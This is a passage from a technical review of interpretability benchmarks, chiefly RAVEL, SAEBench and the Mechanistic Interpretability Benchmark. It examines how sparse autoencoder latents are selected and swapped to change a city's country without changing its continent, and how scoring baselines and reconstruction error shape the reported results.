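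When Guo and colleagues set groups of latents to zero on new prompts, groups with high $\alpha$ also had larger average effects than groups chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. This is good evidence that gradients can guide the choice of latents for control, but weaker evidence that the chosen latents isolate a variable, since a latent that changes the country, the language and the continent together would rank highly. A researcher could also compute $\alpha$ for prompts about the other attributes and reject latents that affect them. For an interchange intervention, the edit from latent $i$ is $(z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$, and the estimate of its effect may be poor for a large swap because it is local.

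### Training a mask on interventions

A learned binary mask is trained on the results of actual swaps, so there is no need to predict their effect. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) selected latents for country and continent this way in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, and Karvonen and colleagues adopted the method for SAEBench in place of RAVEL's classifier. They train each mask on 7,000 examples, and the swap should change the answer in half of them and leave it unchanged in the rest.

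This is the rule closest to the final test, so a failure is harder to blame on the selection. A success is also harder to interpret, because it comes partly from the labels and the training doesn't require a selected latent to respond to countries in any way a person would recognise. A mask can also fit the particular entities in its training pairs. Chaudhary and Geiger drew their training and test pairs from the same 40 cities, to give the autoencoders the best chance, so their scores don't show whether the selected latents work for new cities.

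The average score can also hide a mask that replaces most of the city's representation. In layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask on the ordinary neurons to change a city's country but not its continent. It swapped 89 per cent of the neurons, which is close to a full-vector patch. The country was right 96 per cent of the time and the continent 46 per cent, for an average of 71. With Gao and colleagues' TopK autoencoder, the mask swapped about 70 per cent of the active latents, and the scores were 95 and 51. Both masks mostly replaced the whole city, though an average around 70 might suggest partial separation. Reporting the share of active latents swapped, along with separate cause and isolation scores, reveals this.

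### Choosing afresh for each prompt

Every rule so far fixes one set of latents for the variable. Makelov and colleagues' greedy search instead chooses latents separately for each sentence, which is fairer to a dictionary that spreads a variable over many latents.

A successful search no longer identifies a country feature, because it may use one group of latents to turn Paris into a Japanese city and an unrelated group to do the same for Lyon. The search also needs a target state, which isn't available for cities. A fixed mask can also handle many countries if it includes the latents for all of them, because the swap copies whichever of those latents are active on the second input.

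### Replacing the state or adding the change

After choosing the latents, the researcher has to turn the edited code $\tilde z$ back into a state for the network. They can replace the state with the decoded code $\hat h(\tilde z)$, or with the decoded code plus the reconstruction error $h - \hat h$. Adding the error ensures that only the decoded change enters the state.

A small invented network shows how much this choice can matter. Its state has two numbers. For the country, the network outputs "Japan" if the first number is positive and "France" otherwise. For the language, it outputs "French" if the second number is above 2 and "Japanese" otherwise. The state for Paris is $(-3, 3)$ and the state for Tokyo is $(3, -3)$. The dictionary has separate latents for country and language, and the researcher correctly swaps only the country latents.

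| What the dictionary captures | Reconstruction of Paris | Edit that replaces the state | Edit that keeps the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country in full, language at half its size | (−3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5): Japan, Japanese | (3, 3): Japan, French |
| Country at a third of its size, language in full | (−1, 3) | (1, 3): Japan, French | (−1, 3): France, French |

In the first row, replacing the state lowers the isolation score even though the selection was perfect. The drop comes from the reconstruction rather than the swap, because the reconstruction of Paris already gives "Japanese" before any latent has changed. Keeping the reconstruction error restores the missing part of the language signal and gives the right answers.

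In the second row, the dictionary misses two-thirds of the country signal, which stays in the reconstruction error. Keeping the error preserves that part of the France signal, which outweighs the swap. Replacing the state succeeds only because it discards information about France that the dictionary never represented, so neither method is neutral. Replacement can penalise a dictionary for losing unrelated information, but it can also hide the dictionary's failure to capture the whole variable.

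Reconstruction alone can do severe damage. Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the state at the city's name with its reconstruction, without swapping anything, and measured how often GPT-2 Small still gave the correct country or continent. They used only cities it had answered correctly before. In layer 1, it was still correct 95 per cent of the time with Gao and colleagues' autoencoder, about half the time with another public autoencoder that has the original ReLU design, and at most 1 per cent of the time with one of Braun and colleagues' end-to-end autoencoders. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 86 per cent country accuracy that Chaudhary and Geiger report for swaps with the same autoencoder, so it may reflect a measurement problem. In layer 5, the figures for all the autoencoders were between 61 and 90 per cent.

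### What the benchmarks do

The three main benchmarks differ both in how they select latents and in how they write the edit back:

| Test | How it selects latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, original experiments | Sparse classifier | Dropped |
| SAEBench, RAVEL test | Mask trained for cause and isolation | Dropped |
| MIB | Mask trained to match the causal model | Kept, from the base input |

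RAVEL's formula for turning latents back into a state uses only the decoder and leaves out the reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues warn that the method describes the network less faithfully as this error grows, a problem their other methods don't have.

Karvonen and colleagues dropped the error in SAEBench's RAVEL test because adding it back lowered the cause score and often cut the disentangle score by about 0.02. They usually add it back in two other tests, which set latents to zero and measure the effect on probes. If damage from reconstruction were the main problem, adding the error back should have raised the RAVEL scores. The error may still contain part of the original country, as in the second row of the invented example. The lower cause score is consistent with this explanation, but they don't report a test of it.

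Mueller and colleagues keep the reconstruction error in MIB because, without it, converting a state to latents and back wouldn't recover the state exactly. Reconstruction damage therefore can't explain a poor autoencoder score in MIB, but the score could still be poor because the error contains the variable. Guo and colleagues also keep the error, so the effects they measure come only from changing the latent.

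A score from one benchmark is therefore not directly comparable with a score from another, even for the same autoencoder and the same cities. Running the test both ways would show how much the score depends on the choice. It also helps to run the network on the plain reconstruction with no swap. If "French" has already become "Japanese" at that point, the selected latents did not cause the change.

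## Testing attribute isolation: changing a city's country but not its continent

Most tests of country and continent edits use RAVEL, the dataset by Huang and colleagues. SAEBench and MIB both reuse its questions about cities. The full dataset covers five types of entity:

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent | 3,552 | 150 |
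| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

Some templates are ordinary sentences, while others imitate data files in which the model must fill in a blank after a word such as "continent". For Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates that the model handled best. This left 2,800 entities, and the model answered between 94 and 97 per cent of the prompts correctly, depending on entity type. For latitude and longitude, they accepted any answer within two degrees.

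RAVEL divides the data in two ways. In the entity split, half of the entities are for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, and all three groups use the same templates. A method that has only memorised which latents go with Paris and Tokyo should fail on this split. In the context split, the entities stay the same and the templates differ, so a feature has to work with new wordings.

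### The three scores

Let $e$ be the entity in the base input and $e'$ the entity in the second input. Write $A(e)$ for the value of attribute $A$ for $e$, and $x_A$ for a prompt that asks for it. The cause score of a feature $F$ is the share of swaps that produce the second entity's value:

$$\text{cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow F(x')}(x_A) = A(e')\big]$$

The isolation score uses prompts about the set $O$ of other attributes, and measures how often the original value survives the same swap:

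$$\text{isolation}(A) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{B \in O} \Pr\big[\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow F(x')}(x_B) = B(e)\big]$$

The disentangle score is the average of the two:

$$\text{disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{cause}(A) + \text{isolation}(A)\big)$$

Huang and colleagues average this over the attributes of each entity type, and then over the five types.

This formula gives the target attribute as much weight as all the others combined. Suppose a country edit always changes the country correctly and never changes the continent, time zone, latitude or longitude, but always changes the language. Its isolation score is 80 per cent, because four of the five other attributes stay the same, and its disentangle score is 90 per cent. A method can therefore have a high average even if it completely fails to separate one pair of attributes.

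### Why a score of 50 or even 70 can mean nothing

An edit that does nothing preserves every other attribute but never changes the target, so it scores about 50. Swapping the whole state can also score about 50, by changing the target every time and preserving none of the other attributes.

The score of a useless edit rises when the two entities happen to share a value. Suppose the target is the country, the only other attribute is the continent, and the two cities in a pair are never in the same country. Each cell below gives the cause score, the isolation score and their average:

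| Edit | No pairs share a continent | 40% of pairs share a continent |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0, 100: average 50 | 0, 100: average 50 |
| Swap of the whole state | 100, 0: average 50 | 100, 40: average 70 |
| Perfect country edit | 100, 100: average 100 | 100, 100: average 100 |

In the right-hand column, a whole-state swap gets 20 extra points because some pairs, such as Paris and Madrid, share a continent. If the target is the continent, doing nothing gets those points instead, because the continent is already the expected one for 40 per cent of pairs. Doing nothing also always preserves the country, so it scores 70 too.

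Both kinds of useless edit appear in Huang and colleagues' results for the past tense of new verbs. DAS changed the past tense correctly 92 per cent of the time but preserved the other attributes only 12 per cent of the time, so its edit replaced nearly everything about the verb. Multi-task DAS, which also trains on examples where the answer should stay the same, changed the past tense 1 per cent of the time and preserved the other attributes 88 per cent of the time, so its edit hardly did anything. The averages of the two scores, 52 for DAS and 45 for multi-task DAS, don't show this difference.

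### The original results on Llama 2 7B

Huang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing what to swap. The scores below are disentangle scores in per cent:

| Method | Supervision | New entities | New contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector patch | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
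| Mask on neurons | Expected answers after a swap | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask on neurons | Expected answers after a swap | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Expected answers after a swap | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Expected answers after a swap | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The supervision column describes how each method finds its directions. The autoencoder features and principal components still needed attribute labels afterwards to train the classifier that selected which ones to swap.

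Making no edit would score about as well as the autoencoder. Llama 2 answers about 95 per cent of the unedited prompts correctly, so the score would be roughly 48, plus a little for pairs that already share the target value. The adversarial probe is hardly better. The full-vector patch falls below 50 because it often fails to transfer the new value. Its cause and isolation scores add up to 81 on new entities, so its cause score is at most 81. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers, and a patch at the last token of a long name would leave some of that information in place.

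The results for new cities show more clearly what each edit did:

| Method | Country edit: country changed | Country edit: others kept | Continent edit: continent changed | Continent edit: others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0% | 40.4% | 15.2% | 82.5% |
| Adversarial probe | 55.8% | 38.2% | 21.0% | 89.4% |
| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 86.4% | 67.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 69.2% | 92.1% |

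The autoencoder's country edit usually works but disturbs most of what it should leave alone. Its continent edit rarely changes the continent, and its language edit works even less often, only 5 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues tuned each method for the highest disentangle score, which can favour an edit that does almost nothing when every stronger edit disturbs the other attributes too much.

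Plain DAS changes the country more often than the autoencoder does, but is worse at preserving the other attributes. Multi-task DAS changes the country somewhat less often than plain DAS but preserves the other attributes far better. It scores 73 over all six city attributes, compared with 53 for the autoencoder. This is the study's best evidence that the attributes can be separated in the network's states much better than this autoencoder separated them.

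Even so, the five supervised methods had trouble separating latitude from longitude, just as they did separating country from language. Language and continent were easier to separate. Continent and time zone are linked partly because many time zone names include the continent, as in "Europe/Moscow". Huang and colleagues compare the inseparable pairs to the ripple effects other researchers have found when editing facts in language models, where changing one fact seems to unavoidably change related ones.

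These results are weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. Huang and colleagues trained a separate ReLU autoencoder for each entity type, on only 100,000 sentences. They also selected latents with a classifier and dropped the reconstruction error, so a poor score could come from the dictionary, the selection or the reconstruction.

### Four public autoencoders for GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger ruled out one of these explanations by selecting latents with a mask trained on interventions. They also used four autoencoders that other researchers had trained on general text: a TopK autoencoder by Gao and colleagues, a ReLU autoencoder by Joseph Bloom, and two end-to-end autoencoders by Braun and colleagues, one of which has to reproduce the states of later layers as well.

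The task was designed to be easy for the model. GPT-2 Small knows few facts about cities, so every prompt began with five worked examples, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". The experiment used the 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent the model knew. These gave 1,600 interventions for each target attribute, of which 20 per cent were for testing. The baseline was a mask on the ordinary neurons, and the upper reference point was DAS with a mask trained together with the rotation.

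The table gives the results for layer 1, in per cent:

| What the mask selects from | Country edit: country changed | Country edit: continent kept | Continent edit: continent changed | Continent edit: country kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| TopK autoencoder | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |
| End-to-end autoencoder | 84 | 24 | 24 | 81 |
| End-to-end, with later layers | 86 | 33 | 32 | 82 |
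| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |

The neurons average 71 for the country edit and 72 for the continent edit, and the TopK autoencoder averages 73 for both. Although the two neuron averages are almost the same, the country mask gets its score by replacing nearly everything about the city, while the continent mask swaps only 12 per cent of the neurons and leaves the city mostly intact.

The likely explanation is that the two cities share a continent in a little under half of the pairs. A complete swap would then change the country in every pair and keep the continent in those that share one, for an average of about 73. Doing nothing would keep the country in every pair and give the expected continent in those that share one, for an average of about 74. On this set of cities, features that don't separate country from continent at all should therefore get a disentangle score near 70.

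Chaudhary and Geiger plot a baseline, the score of an intervention that swaps nothing, but don't list its values in their tables. For neurons, where nothing is lost in reconstruction, it should equal 50 plus half the percentage of pairs that share the target attribute. If 48 per cent of pairs share a continent, the baseline for the continent edit would be 74. The baseline for the country edit should be lower, because fewer cities share a country. Comparing the country edit with this lower baseline would make it look like progress, even though swapping everything would score just as well. A fair test therefore needs both baselines, one that swaps nothing and one that swaps everything.

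The TopK autoencoder's advantage over neurons on the country edit is also small. It keeps the continent five percentage points more often, or in at most 16 more of the 320 test interventions. In layer 5, its average for the country edit fell to 70, three points below the neurons' average. The end-to-end autoencoders kept the continent only 24 to 33 per cent of the time in layer 1, which is worse than a complete swap should do. Their reconstructions must have damaged the state beyond any effect of the swap.

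DAS shows that the poor scores don't come from the task. It swapped 76 per cent of its rotated coordinates for the country edit and still kept the continent 93 per cent of the time, so a large edit can isolate an attribute if it moves the right directions. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that separate linear subspaces hold the country and the continent. This may be somewhat optimistic, because the same 40 cities appear in training and testing, and DAS can fit them with far more parameters than a mask has. The DAS skyline drops after layer 7, which they attribute to the model moving information about the city to other tokens.

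### RAVEL in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues adopted the trained mask for SAEBench and applied it to a much larger collection of dictionaries. Their version of RAVEL keeps two entity types, cities (with the attributes country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They use the 500 entities and 90 templates that the model answers most accurately, and test each mask on 3,000 examples outside its training set.

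The comparison covers more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, all trained on the same text in the same order so that differences in data wouldn't affect the results. The designs are ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, a variant of the ReLU design whose penalty gradually approaches a count of active latents. Each design was trained at three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and several levels of sparsity, from about 20 to as many as 1,000 active latents per state. The main results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

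Among the largest dictionaries, with between 40 and 200 active latents per state, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on RAVEL and ReLU autoencoders did worst. The other designs fell in between, and Karvonen and colleagues say that SAEBench's measures often do not clearly distinguish these designs. The Matryoshka advantage may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries, and above 200 active latents the design is often no better than the others.

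Karvonen and colleagues think the Matryoshka design helps because it preserves general latents, which an ordinary autoencoder tends to replace with several narrower ones as its dictionary grows. In an extreme case, an ordinary autoencoder might have a latent for each European country and none for Europe, so no choice of latents could change the continent without changing the country. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct every state using only its first few latents, so its training favors keeping general ones. SAEBench's other measures of separation support this explanation more directly than RAVEL does, because several of them get worse as ordinary dictionaries grow.

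Sparsity had a clearer effect. RAVEL scores generally rose with the number of active latents, and the best results came from dictionaries with more than 400 active per state. Researchers usually prefer 20 to 200, where individual latents are easiest to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that each latent in a very sparse dictionary has to represent several concepts, which makes the concepts harder to separate. Having more active latents may also help by giving the mask more to choose from for each city. If so, part of the improvement comes from the labels used to train the mask rather than from individual latents that isolate attributes better.

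The supervised skyline in SAEBench combines multi-task DAS with a mask and scores 0.87. It has many more parameters than a mask alone, so Karvonen and colleagues trained it for ten passes through the data instead of two. In this version, the edit always replaces the state with the decoded latents, so a mask that swaps nothing does not guarantee a score of 0.5. A bad enough dictionary still damages the state and can score about 0.3.

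### What later dictionaries changed

The scores in SAEBench are well above those from 2024. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's RAVEL test five times on a public JumpReLU autoencoder with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. On average, the edit changed the target attribute 67.6 per cent of the time and preserved the others 73.6 per cent of the time, for a disentangle score of 0.706. A version with about 16,000 latents scored 0.696.

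Part of the rise from 48.6 per cent to about 70 comes from an easier test. SAEBench leaves out verbs, latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues included and on which even multi-task DAS did poorly. The supervised reference also rose, from 60 per cent on new entities to 87. The later autoencoder still falls 16 points short of its reference, compared with about 12 points in the original experiments. But the original autoencoder did no better than leaving the state alone, whereas the Gemma Scope edit changes most targets and preserves most of the other attributes. The general-purpose dictionary therefore separates the attributes, though incompletely, when a trained mask selects its latents.

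Several later attempts to improve dictionaries had little or mixed effect on RAVEL scores. For example, *C²R* (2026) adds a training constraint to address two common faults: a concept splits across several narrow latents, or a general latent stays off because a more specific one activates in its place. The constraint made both faults less common in BatchTopK autoencoders but left the RAVEL score about the same. A mask that can select any number of latents may already compensate for some splitting.

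Training autoencoders to preserve the model's output has also produced uneven results. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), autoencoders trained end to end preserved the model's predictions about as well as the alternatives but scored notably lower on RAVEL. This agrees with Chaudhary and Geiger's results on GPT-2 Small. The study also briefly fine-tuned ordinary autoencoders to preserve both the state and the model's output. RAVEL scores improved for ReLU-based designs, while those for TopK-based designs changed less and tended to fall.

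The largest improvement so far comes from Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Their method, BeFOND, starts from a guess about which latents are present and revises it several times for each state, instead of using an encoder. Each latent's activation is a probability.

The repeated revision helps when directions overlap. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are directions of length one with $d_1^\top d_2 = 0.6$, and the state is exactly $d_1$. Comparing the state with each direction separately gives 1 for the first latent and 0.6 for the second, which looks like evidence that both are present. If the first latent already has activation $r_1$, the evidence left for the second is

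$$d_2^\top (h - r_1 d_1) = 0.6\,(1 - r_1)$$

This falls to zero as $r_1$ approaches 1, so the first latent explains away the apparent evidence for the second. An ordinary encoder can learn a threshold that suppresses the false signal, but it might also suppress a weak true one. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when directions overlap, an encoder that computes each latent from a single fixed projection of the state can't in general find the exact probability that the latent is present. BeFOND also adjusts its training updates so that a feature's rarity doesn't slow the learning of its direction.

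Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and two standard designs on 50 million tokens and scored them with SAEBench's RAVEL test on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Autoencoder | Disentangle, 16,384 latents | Disentangle, 524,288 latents | Cause, 524,288 latents | Isolation, 524,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.729 | 0.748 | 0.719 | 0.776 |
| Matryoshka | 0.731 | 0.743 | 0.708 | 0.778 |
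| BeFOND | 0.786 | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.854 |

BeFOND improves both the cause and isolation scores, so its higher average doesn't come from making the edit weaker or stronger. It also beats the Gemma Scope autoencoder of the same size, which scored 0.756 after training on 8 billion tokens. Another autoencoder that also revised its latents repeatedly, but learned its dictionary with a standard optimiser, scored only 0.685 at the larger size, so repeated revision alone doesn't explain the gain.

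Vafaii and colleagues didn't find the advantage for Matryoshka autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues reported in SAEBench. With about 65,000 latents, the size at which SAEBench showed the clearest advantage, BatchTopK scored 0.745 and Matryoshka 0.737. Vafaii and colleagues trained on a tenth as much text and rescaled the states beforehand, so the two studies don't directly conflict, but the Matryoshka advantage on RAVEL seems to depend on how the autoencoders are trained. Both standard designs also improved slightly with size, so larger dictionaries of these kinds don't necessarily do worse on this test.

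BeFOND scores 0.827, within about four points of SAEBench's supervised skyline. This is much closer than any autoencoder came in the 2024 studies, and it weakens the view that dictionaries learned without labels must do far worse than supervised methods at separating known attributes. BeFOND needs more computation, however, because it uses ten rounds of revision for each state, while an ordinary autoencoder needs one pass through its encoder.

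## Comparing methods across tasks: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL tests facts that a network looks up, such as a city's country. An autoencoder might do better or worse on something the network works out from the prompt. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, covers both. One of its two tracks concerns circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. The causal variable track compares ways of dividing an internal state into features:

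| Task | Variables | Networks | Networks with an autoencoder score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an object's colour, with four options | Position and letter of the right answer | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma, Llama |
| School science questions, with four options | Position and letter of the right answer | Gemma, Llama | Gemma, Llama |
| Two-digit addition | Carry | Gemma, Llama | Gemma, Llama |
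| RAVEL's cities | Country, continent, language | Gemma, Llama | Gemma, Llama |
| Name completion | Position and identity of the repeated name | GPT-2 Small | None |

### What an entry contains and how it is scored

An entry has four parts: a function that turns a state into features, the inverse of that function, a list of the features that hold the variable, and a rule for choosing the token to edit. The rule is necessary because the right token isn't always in the same position. For example, the position of the correct answer's letter changes with the length of the question. Entrants can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard scores them on a private test set.

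Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the causal model, $X$ the variable, $F$ the chosen features and $D$ the set of input pairs. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the edited network and the edited causal model give the same answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{M}_{F\leftarrow F(x')}(x) = \mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(x')}(x)\big]$$

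In the cities task, half of the prompts are about the attribute under test and half are about another attribute, so a single score combines cause and isolation. The benchmark has no separate score for isolation.

Mueller and colleagues report results for a full-vector patch, DAS, and learned masks on neurons, principal components and autoencoder latents. The latents come from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar public collection for Llama 3.1 8B. All three masks are trained on the same expected answers, so any difference between them comes from the coordinates.

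The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps the best score from a few token positions at each layer, then reports both the average over layers and the score at the best layer. The average penalises a method for layers where none of the tested tokens holds the variable, so the best-layer score is a better measure of what a researcher who can choose the site could achieve. But taking the highest of 26 or 32 scores also favours lucky results, especially for the colour questions, which have a test set of only 50.

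### The scores, and what a useless edit would get

The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B in per cent, with the best layer in brackets. The last row, from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), shows the results of swapping random subspaces of the same size as the ones DAS used.

| Method | Position, colour questions | Position, science questions | Continent | Country | Language |
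|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 76 (88) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (84) | 63 (80) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 52 (81) | 64 (81) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) |
| Mask on latents | 51 (65) | 54 (70) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Full-vector patch | 44 (77) | 43 (74) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 61 (62) | 50 (51) | 55 (55) |

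The random scores differ because an edit with no effect scores higher on some tasks than on others. For the colour questions, the pairs fall into three equally weighted groups, in which the position, the letters, or both change. When only the letters change, the original answer is still correct, so an edit with no effect gets that group right and the other two wrong. For cities, such an edit scores points for the same reasons as in RAVEL's own scores.

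Relative to these floors, the public autoencoder did worse on the cities than on the position tests, although the raw gaps to DAS look smaller on the cities. The latents' best score is 13 points below that of DAS on continent and 28 points below on position in the colour questions, but a random subspace already gets 62 on continent. The latents achieve 43 per cent of DAS's gain over the random subspace on continent, 31 per cent on country and 27 per cent on language, compared with 53 and 67 per cent on the two position tests. Averaged over layers, the autoencoder barely beat the random subspace on continent and fell slightly below it on country and language.

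### Whether latents are the worst coordinates

Mueller and colleagues conclude that latents are no better than neurons, and their scores support this. In their discussion, they also rank the mask on latents below every other method except the full-vector patch, though they exempt the colour questions because principal components did badly there. Their scores do not support this ranking.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives an autoencoder score for 16 combinations of a network and a variable. When scores are averaged over layers, autoencoder latents beat principal components in ten combinations, tie in one and lose in five. The paper attributes principal components' poor results on the colour questions to the small training set of about 100 examples. A small training set can't explain the results for cities, which have 100,000 training examples and where latents lead in all six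 comparisons. At the best layer, however, principal components win nine comparisons, latents win four, and three are ties.

Averaged over layers, neurons score higher than latents in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 4 points for cities and 6 to 14 points for the multiple-choice questions. At the best layer, latents score higher in three comparisons, each by one point. The order also depends on the experiment, since latents did slightly better than neurons when Chang and colleagues trained masks for the colour questions.

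A comparison with the full-vector patch is more revealing. At the best layer, swapping the whole state beats the mask on latents in all eight of the multiple-choice comparisons. In Gemma's science questions, for example, the patch transfers the letter 100 per cent of the time and the mask on latents 89 per cent. A mask on neurons or principal components can always copy the whole state by selecting every coordinate. A mask on latents can't, because MIB keeps the base input's reconstruction error. Even if the mask selects every latent, the edited state is

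$$h_{\text{new}} = \hat h' + (h - \hat h)$$

where $\hat h'$ is the reconstruction of the second input. If the error $h - \hat h$ still contains part of the original answer, that part stays in place. The other likely explanation is that the mask had trouble choosing among so many latents. A shortage of examples probably isn't the main cause, since the science questions have 2,251 training examples and show the same pattern. Swapping every latent without any mask would separate the two explanations.

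### The missing result for name completion

On name completion, the two variables are the position and identity signals that the S-inhibition heads send in GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts how these signals affect the logit difference:

$$L = b + \beta_{\text{pos}}\,s_{\text{pos}} + \beta_{\text{id}}\,s_{\text{id}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 if that signal still matches the sentence and −1 if the edit has reversed it. The score is the mean squared error between this prediction and the edited network's logit difference, so lower is better:

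| Method | Position of the repeated name | Identity of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Mask on neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask on principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Swap of whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

For position, the differences are tiny compared with the 16.19 error that Muratore and Mathis measured without any edit. For identity, the error without an edit is only 5.39, and their own run of DAS scored 2.93 instead of the published 2.08, so the identity ranking is unreliable. The comparison includes no autoencoder, so the work of Makelov and colleagues is still the best evidence about latents on this task.

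### Stronger supervised methods

In the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, the only team in the causal variable track entered two versions of its nonlinear DAS. One passes the features through tanh, a function that squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other puts a small neural network before this step:

$$\hat x = \tanh\big(W_d\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_u x)\big)$$

where $x$ contains the features, $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, and GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The best-layer results for cities in Llama 3.1 were well above those of ordinary DAS:

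| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS with a small network | 89 | 78 | 79 |
| DAS with tanh only | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask on latents | 72 | 57 | 57 |

The version with the small network raised the best score for the position of the answer in Llama's colour questions from 91 to 94. The simpler version did just as well on cities, so the extra flexibility can't explain most of the gain there. Arad and colleagues state that the small network is used only during training. If the final swap is linear, the map is less likely to compute the variable itself.

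These results make the autoencoder look worse. For the country attribute in Llama 3.1, it was seven points behind DAS and is now 22 points behind the best supervised method. The original DAS score had understated how well a method could control the country at the tested sites.

Muratore and Mathis changed the labels instead of the map. Instead of writing a causal model, the researcher lists the possible answers $o_1, \dots, o_k$ for each prompt and states how a swap should affect them. For the position variable, the list is simply the prompt's four letters in order. The network then provides its own probabilities for these answers:

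$$q_i(x) = \frac{p(o_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(o_j \mid x)}$$

If the network gives the four letters probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, with the other 0.20 going to other words, dividing by their total, 0.80, gives 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.75. Training looks for a subspace that, when swapped into another question, makes the network spread its probability over that question's four positions in the same way. The swap is the same as in DAS. For cities, the rule also requires the original probabilities to stay the same when the prompt asks about a different attribute.

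At its best layer, this method matched or beat the published DAS score on nearly every multiple-choice and arithmetic test, and was about a point behind on the others. Part of that result came from more training. With equal training at one layer of Gemma, the method scored 90.2 per cent on position and DAS scored 91.7. On cities, it scored below DAS in all six comparisons, by one to seven points at the best layer, probably because the network's probabilities were often spread over many attribute values. For example, the correct continent was the most likely value on only 44 per cent of prompts.

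They also shuffled the carefully chosen pairs, giving each base question a random partner from the same set. This lowered DAS's accuracy by 0.1 points when the targets were the network's own probabilities and by 1.3 points when they were the correct answers. Random pairs drawn from all 383 usable questions gave 90.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.4 per cent for carefully chosen pairs with correct answers as targets. DAS's advantage over a dictionary on this task therefore depends little on the correct answers or the choice of pairs. It seems to come from adjusting the directions according to how a swap changes the output. The mask on latents is also trained on swaps, but it can only choose among directions that the autoencoder has already fixed.

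Training on correct answers can even make the reference less accurate. Muratore and Mathis looked at 111 pairs of science questions in which Gemma got the second question wrong. A faithful swap should transfer the wrong answer, because the network's state contains that answer. The subspace trained on the network's own probabilities transferred it 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for one trained on the correct answers. MIB leaves out questions that the network gets wrong, so this difference doesn't appear in its scores.

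The position variable also passed a check that would be useful for autoencoders. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on questions with capital-letter labels and then changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both questions, the swap worked every time. When only the second question used digits, it worked on 92 to 96 per cent of pairs. When only the base question used digits, it worked on fewer than half. DAS showed the same pattern. The subspace evidently holds the position independently of the second question's labels, although the network seems to rely partly on something else when answering with a digit.

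### Mixtures of factor analyzers

The methods above find better directions with the help of expected answers or interventions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, changed the unsupervised part instead. Where a sparse autoencoder uses the same directions for every state, a mixture of factor analyzers divides the space of states into regions and gives each region a few directions of its own. A state in region $k$ has the form

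$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that affects each coordinate independently. The method works as follows:

1. A clustering algorithm groups the network's states, and the centres of the groups become the initial $\mu_k$.
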